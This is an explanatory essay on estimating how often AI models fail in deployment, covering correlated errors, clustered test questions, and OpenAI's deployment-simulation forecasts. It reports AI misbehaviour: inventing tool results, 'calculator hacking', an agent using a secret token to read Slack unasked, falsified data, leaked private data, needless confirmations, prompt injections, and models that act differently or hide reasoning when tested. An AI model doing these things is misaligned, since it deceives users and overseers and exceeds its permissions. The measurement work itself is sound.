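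*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Even if every model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions. On one of the 160, all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, and on six others 36 of them did. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make correct answers look wrong. But a majority vote would give a deployer no protection on questions where the models do share an error.

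A deployer needs to know how often two models are wrong together as well as how often their wrong answers agree, because two models could always agree when both are wrong but almost never be wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. It pairs each of one model's repeated answers with each of the other's, leaves out the pairs in which both are right, and calculates the share of the remaining pairs in which both give the same wrong answer. With five answers from each model, there are 25 pairs. If both models are right in five pairs and give the same wrong answer in six, the measure is 6/20, or 30%.

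Suppose a company asks two models every question and sends any disagreement to a person. Each model is wrong on 1% of queries. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 100 queries per million. If the second model were wrong on 30% of the queries that the first gets wrong, both would be wrong on 3,000. At the agreement rates of 42% and 60%, both models would give the same wrong answer on 1,260 to 1,800 of these, and no person would see them.

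### Test questions that come in groups

When test questions aren't independent, a measured rate is less certain than it looks. In a reading test, several questions may refer to the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. Ten questions about one passage therefore provide less information than ten questions about different passages.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences called *clustered standard errors*. For each pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' distances from the overall average. If the questions tend to go right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive, and the standard error increases:

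clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (sum of these products) / N²

Here N is the number of questions, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column of the table below gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
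|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, questions about passages | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM, mathematics problems in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP but is almost three times as informative by this measure, so the number of questions alone is a poor guide to how precise a test is.

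Some of Wang's machine-written questions may be close variants of others. If these variants had the same effect as the translations in MGSM, the interval for Llama-3.1-8B's catastrophic errors would widen from 7,100–13,300 per million to about 5,500–17,400. Wang's paper doesn't group similar questions, so the effect could be larger or close to zero.

### Nine thousand answers to ninety prompts

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) had each model answer 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark of risky requests, 100 times each at temperature 0. An answer counted as a failure if it was harmful, was incoherent, or didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request. Broadwater then multiplied each model's failure rate by the number of queries, which gave estimates of 19,504 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma 3N E4B, a small model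 from Google, and 7,821 for GPT-OSS-20B.

The calculation treats every answer as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this an approximation, acknowledges that the resulting uncertainty estimates may be optimistic, and says the method doesn't model correlated failures.

The size of the problem depends on how consistently each prompt succeeds or fails. If all 9,000 answers were independent, the 95% range for Gemma would be about 18,700 to 20,300 failures per 100,000. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the study would contain only 90 independent observations, and the range would be about 11,300 to 27,700. The first range would be reasonable for predicting failures if users sent exactly these 90 prompts again. For other prompts of the same kind, the width of the correct range is somewhere between these two.

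Asking each question more than once reduces the uncertainty in the average score only up to a point. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Broadwater allows for this in one comparison, between temperatures, by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers.

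The difference between Gemma and GPT-OSS is probably not due to chance even in the worst case, where it is about 2.3 times its standard error. But if only harmful answers count as failures, the estimates fall to 5,361 per 100,000 for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS, and with 90 independent observations per model, a difference that large could be due to chance.

Broadwater also argues that tests with few answers per prompt make models look safer than they are. With three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfectly safe. Under the same scoring rule, the rates from 100 answers per prompt give 0.876 and 0.924. But the number of answers doesn't change the expected average, and chance alone would rarely produce such large gaps, so something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the grading or the state of the service.

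Running each prompt more times helps reveal those that fail only occasionally, as Angell and colleagues found with harmful requests. Broadwater's study is good evidence that some apparently safe prompts fail occasionally, but much weaker evidence for the number of failures in real traffic.

### When clean tests stop helping

If failures come in runs, a clean test can also be misleading. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the probability p that any one test fails, and the probability r that a failure is followed by another. The probability of n clean tests in a row is

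(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r)p/(1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If r equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If r is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the upper limit from the rule of three is about ten times as high. After four thousand answers without a failure, we could then conclude only that the rate is probably below 7,500 per million, instead of 750.

An assessor rarely knows r. Salako and Zhao therefore ask how confident an assessor can be who merely suspects that the tests are correlated. They use a target from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where a safety system had to fail on no more than one in 10,000 demands. Suppose an assessor starts out 63% confident that a system meets this target. The assessor also gives a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests, and takes the most pessimistic view compatible with these beliefs. Their theorem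 then gives approximately these results:

| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 17% |

If the assessor slightly doubts that the tests are independent, confidence that the system meets the target rises at first, peaks and then falls towards zero, even though every test is clean. A system with perfectly correlated tests either passes all of them or fails all of them. If it fails slightly more often than the target allows, it still has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. A system that meets the target with independent failures, at a rate of 1 in 20,000, has less than a 1% chance of passing 100,000 tests. A very long clean record therefore makes many of the systems that meet the target less likely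 relative to those that miss it and have correlated tests.

A deployer can often exclude this extreme case, because a test that has found a few unrelated errors among many clean answers rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results in which doubt about independence did much less damage if the assessor thought the software might have no faults at all. The absence of faults is plausible for a small safety program but not for a language model.

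Salako and Zhao mention that a test might find no failures because it is too easy or because the checker misses them. Either problem would affect every question at once, so adding more questions wouldn't help. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), concludes that the independence assumption sometimes has "little to no" effect on how cautious an assessment is, and sometimes has an effect too large to ignore.

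### Aftershocks and backup pumps

Earthquakes aren't independent, because a large one triggers many aftershocks. When seismologists estimate long-term hazard, they often remove the aftershocks from the record first, a step called *declustering*, so that they can treat the remaining earthquakes as roughly independent. But aftershocks also damage buildings, so a hazard estimate that leaves them out can be too low.

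A deployer could similarly count incidents instead of errors, treating all the bad answers from one faulty update as a single incident. If incidents are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, then

expected errors = expected incidents × average errors per incident

variance of errors = expected incidents × average of (errors per incident)²

The variance depends on the square of the number of errors in each incident, so large incidents affect it much more than they affect the average. With 0.01 incidents expected per million queries and 1,000 errors in each, the expected count is 10 errors and the standard deviation is 100. If the deployer records incidents without recording how many errors each one caused, the expected count of errors can't be calculated from those records.

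Nuclear engineers face the problem in backup systems. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to start. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail once in a million attempts. But a flood, a maintenance mistake or a design flaw could disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that some fraction of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both. If that fraction is 10%, both pumps fail about 101 times per million attempts. Nearly all of these failures have a shared cause, so making each pump less likely to fail on its own would hardly help.

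One remedy is to make the backup as different as possible. At Sizewell B, according to Salako and Zhao, the main protection system runs on software and the secondary one is hardwired. A software bug in the first can't disable the second, although something else might disable both. A second language model is a less independent backup, especially if it was trained on similar text.

### Where the assumption does little harm

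Weak correlation hardly matters for a small deployment. With a correlation of 0.0001, the standard deviation of the error count over the law firm's 500 daily queries would be only 2.5% higher than with independence. Over a million queries, the same correlation multiplies the standard deviation by ten, because there are so many more pairs of queries.

Assuming independence also helps a deployer spot faults. Suppose the customer-service bot with 10,000 queries a day has Llama-3.1-8B's catastrophic error rate. It should make about 98 catastrophic errors a day, with a standard deviation of about 10 if queries are independent. The chance of 150 or more in a day would then be less than one in a million. If the bot does make 150, the deployer should look for a shared cause, such as a new version of the model or a popular question that it gets wrong.

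The deployer can also measure overdispersion directly by comparing daily counts. If their standard deviation is 20 instead of 10, the variance is about four times what would be expected under independence, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.0003 between queries on the same day. If the days are independent, the count for a million queries over 100 days will have a standard deviation of about 200, but it could be much higher if faults last for weeks. A benchmark run on a single day can't measure this overdispersion, because all its answers come from the same version of the service.

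## Whether test rates match real use

Even a perfectly measured benchmark error rate can give a deployer the wrong count, because real users ask different questions. Few deployments receive as many trap questions as Wang's benchmark contains. The real rate also depends on who the users are, whether any are attackers, what the company changes after launch, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

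### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", which come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, warns that error rates on such prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the error rates of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, on both challenging prompts and production traffic. The table converts some of these rates to failures per million.

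| Behaviour | On challenging prompts | In real ChatGPT traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 210,000 | 634 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 169,000 | 137 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 67,000 | 1,102 | 61 |
| Hate | 57,000 | 390 | 150 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 114 | – |
| Extremism | 0 | 46 | – |

The prompts exaggerated some behaviours far more than others, by factors ranging from 61 to more than 1,200, so a deployer can't correct the test rates by dividing them all by the same number. The prompts also produced no failures for two behaviours that do occur in real traffic. Even the order of the test rates is wrong. Violence was 2.5 times as common as sexual content on the prompts, but only one-eighth as common in real traffic.

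A sample of ordinary traffic has the opposite weakness, because it may contain few attackers. Attackers look for queries that make a model fail and try them repeatedly. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against 1,810 *indirect prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

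If attackers made 100 such sets of 15 attempts for every million ordinary tasks, they would succeed 8.5 times on average. If the agent also did the same damage unprompted once in a million tasks, attackers would account for almost 90% of the cases. A test on traffic from before the attackers arrived would miss all the cases they caused.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, tested a more direct way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They call it *deployment simulation*, and it has five steps:

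1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of behaviours to track.
4. Have a judge, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, check the replies for each behaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, have the same judge check the new model's real conversations, and compare the two rates.

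The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours, from harassment to lying about the use of a tool. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates measured in real use describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

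The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the model's release. The team then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Forecasts against a simple guess

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts for three models. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The paper also compares how well the simulation and the challenging prompts predicted the direction of change in 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation was right in 12 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

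But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The planned statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would compare at least this well by chance 66% of the time.

A high correlation is a weak test here, because common behaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the real rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the guess that nothing will change. The median error is a factor of 1.5 for both. The methods differ in which behaviours they get wrong, as these rates per million replies show:

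| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 650 | 1,982 | 2,068 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 450 | 226 | 176 |
| Hate | 179 | 251 | 390 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning called untrue | 2,677 | 1,272 | 3,223 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 126 | 106 | 321 |
| Calculator hacking | 110 | 17 | 352 |

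The simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. Its least accurate forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only three.

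The 92% figure also overstates how well the simulation would work before a release, because it covers only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows in advance which rates those will be. Across all 27 comparisons for disallowed content, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses on large changes were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change.

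A deployer could combine the two sources by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. Any bias that affects both simulations equally would cancel. For GPT-5.4's nine kinds of disallowed content, this would have given a typical error of 1.4-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for the simulation alone and 1.65-fold for the old rate alone. The gain is small and based on only nine behaviours, so it would need testing on future releases.

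All these forecasts predict what the judge will flag, including its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags the same kind of harmless reply before and after the release, the forecast can look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too high.

### Errors from the environment and from the traffic

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulated service doesn't work like the real one. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The traffic is then correct, so any remaining difference from the real rate comes from the environment (apart from chance):

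forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

The first factor is the error from traffic, and the second is the error from the environment. Suppose the judge flags 40 replies per million on old conversations and 20 per million on new ones, while the real rate is 60 per million. The traffic error doubles the forecast, and the environment error cuts it to a third. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 40 is a third below the real rate.

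For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is fairly good news, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, and it has since corrected this.

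Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to forecast. The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and a database of past responses, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

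Traffic can also shift after a release. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, so a rate from launch week can soon be out of date. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions. Williams and colleagues now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

Older public data still help. When the team replayed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A hospital with records of its staff's questions could do better by replaying them with each model it is considering, if its privacy rules allow.

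### What 700,000 conversations can miss

After GPT-5.4's release, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It assumed that it would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 28.6 per million would occur 20 times on average in a sample of this size, and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. The team allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours, which raises the chance of missing at least one to 5%. The search can therefore rule out only new behaviours more common than about 29 per million.

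A behaviour with a rate of 10 per million would occur seven times on average in the sample, with only a 17% chance of occurring ten or more times. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, it would occur 25,000 times a day.

The limit is lower for behaviours that the judge is already set up to detect. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure any rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or 5 per million. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million would have about a 10% chance of including it, so a deployer worried about such failures also needs adversarial testing or a way to extrapolate to unseen errors.

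### Coding tasks graded by severity

OpenAI has since added severity levels to the simulation. For Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its employees, and a judge graded any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

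| Severity level | GPT-5.6 Sol, per million tasks | GPT-6 Astra, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 194,600 | 136,200 |
| 3 or above | 1,346 | 627 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, without asking permission.

Astra's count at level 3 or above is based on 34 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 450 to 880 per million. Astra had no level 4 cases, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate of up to 55 per million. It had 30% fewer tasks than the other model at levels 1 and 2 but 53% fewer at level 3 or above, so a forecast based on the change in mild cases would have underestimated the improvement in more severe ones.

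Some of that improvement may not be real, because the judge looked for misalignment in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend in the British government's pre-release tests.

### Models that recognise a test

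A model shows *evaluation awareness* if it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed conversations in simulated deployment. The replayed conversations therefore seemed about as natural to the model as real ones.

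Test awareness distorts an expected count only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model makes severe errors in 0.1% of answers to questions it classifies as tests and in 1% of its other answers. If it classifies 80% of test questions as tests, its test rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%, or 2,800 per million. If it also classifies 5% of real queries as tests, its real rate is 0.955%, or 9,550 per million.

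Most researchers fear that tests understate how often models cause harm in real use, and there is some evidence for this. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it.

But awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings. All six respected them less often in the test than in comparable real coding sessions, with gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones.

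Success depended on what a model inferred the test was for. When it correctly inferred that it was supposed to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Still, if awareness of being tested can raise or lower a rate, a deployer can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

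A model's written remarks about being tested are also an incomplete measure of its awareness. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Excluding the tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 cases than Sol. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain this difference, but unwritten awareness still could.

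Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, was more cautious about its own results for Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 1,700 per million, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. References to being tested appeared in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples from Astra, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are weak evidence of how well aligned the model is.

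### Severity in 1.5 million real conversations

Researchers can measure a rate directly in real conversations instead of forecasting it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They graded each conversation for *disempowerment potential*, its potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. On the scale for beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot or providing fabricated information is severe.

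Anthropic published the results as one conversation in so many. The table converts them to counts per million conversations at each level.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 16,700 (1 in 60) | 4,100 (1 in 245) | 770 (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgments | 14,300 (1 in 70) | 4,800 (1 in 210) | 480 (1 in 2,100) |
| Actions | 21,300 (1 in 47) | 8,800 (1 in 113) | 170 (1 in 6,000) |

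Potential distortion of actions is the most common of the three kinds at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level. From moderate to severe, the count falls by a factor of about 5 for beliefs and 53 for actions. Measuring only the milder levels would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the severe level.

The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some kind of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. A company that offers relationship advice should therefore expect many more such conversations per million than the average for Claude. Its share of vulnerable users may also differ. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common in conversations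 with vulnerable users.

The ratings measure potential, so a conversation rated severe may not have changed anything. The user may already have held the false belief, or may ignore Claude's answer. The scale for actions mostly measures how much a user delegates, so the rating could still be severe for someone who hands over many decisions and is happy with the results. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation and didn't know what the user did next.

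OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.4 in real use cover some similar behaviours. Per million replies, 52 reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, 321 encouraged harmful emotional dependence, and 37 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide. The 52 isn't directly comparable with the 770 Claude conversations per million that had severe potential to distort beliefs, so the 15-fold difference doesn't measure how dangerous Claude is relative to ChatGPT. The Claude rate is per conversation, and some of the severe conversations ran to more than 50 exchanges. The two companies also used different definitions and judges.

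### From a severe answer to harm

A deployer can turn an expected count of severe answers into an expected number of harmful outcomes by multiplying it by the probability of each step in between:

n × P(severe) × P(read) × P(believed) × P(acted on) × P(not caught)

where each probability applies only to the answers that got through the previous steps. Suppose an assistant gives a law firm 1,000 answers with serious legal errors. If staff read 90% of them, believe 60% of those, act on half of what they believe and fail to catch 10% of the resulting mistakes, 27 answers do harm. If all four probabilities were half as large, fewer than two would.

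The last step depends heavily on the kind of error. Suppose 900 of those answers invent a court case and 100 misstate what a real case decided. Reviewers can easily discover an invented case by looking it up, so they might catch 99% of the invented cases but only half of the misstatements. If staff acted on every answer that passed review, they would rely on 9 invented cases and 50 misstatements. The misstatements would cause most of the harm, although they are rarer and would probably score lower on Wang's scale.

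Sharma and colleagues measured the middle steps, which few others have done. When a conversation had at least moderate potential for distortion, they also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. In 480 conversations per million, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Another 180 per million showed signs of a distorted action, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and 2% of those with the same potential to distort actions.

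Both shares are probably too low, because a user who regrets an action may never return to tell Claude. There were slightly more distorted actions (180) than conversations with severe potential for them (170), so many of the actions probably came from conversations with moderate potential. A deployer who counted only the severe conversations could miss much of the harm.

The researchers mention lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble in their summaries of such cases, but don't give rates. User feedback wouldn't supply these rates, because people who had apparently adopted a false belief gave Claude a thumbs-up more often than average, while those who had taken a distorted action did so less often. A company that relied on complaints would hear about some regretted messages but few false beliefs.

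An AI agent can cause harm without anyone reading or believing an answer, for example by deleting a file or sending a payment, so catching the mistake matters most. OpenAI tested one safeguard, a policy requiring the model to get the user's approval before certain consequential actions. In deliberately difficult workplace tasks, the policy reduced the share with a bad outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. That is a 57% reduction for one model and 12% for the other, so a deployer can't assume that a safeguard will work as well on the next model. The policy didn't reduce Astra's leaks of private data, which occurred at a rate of 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.
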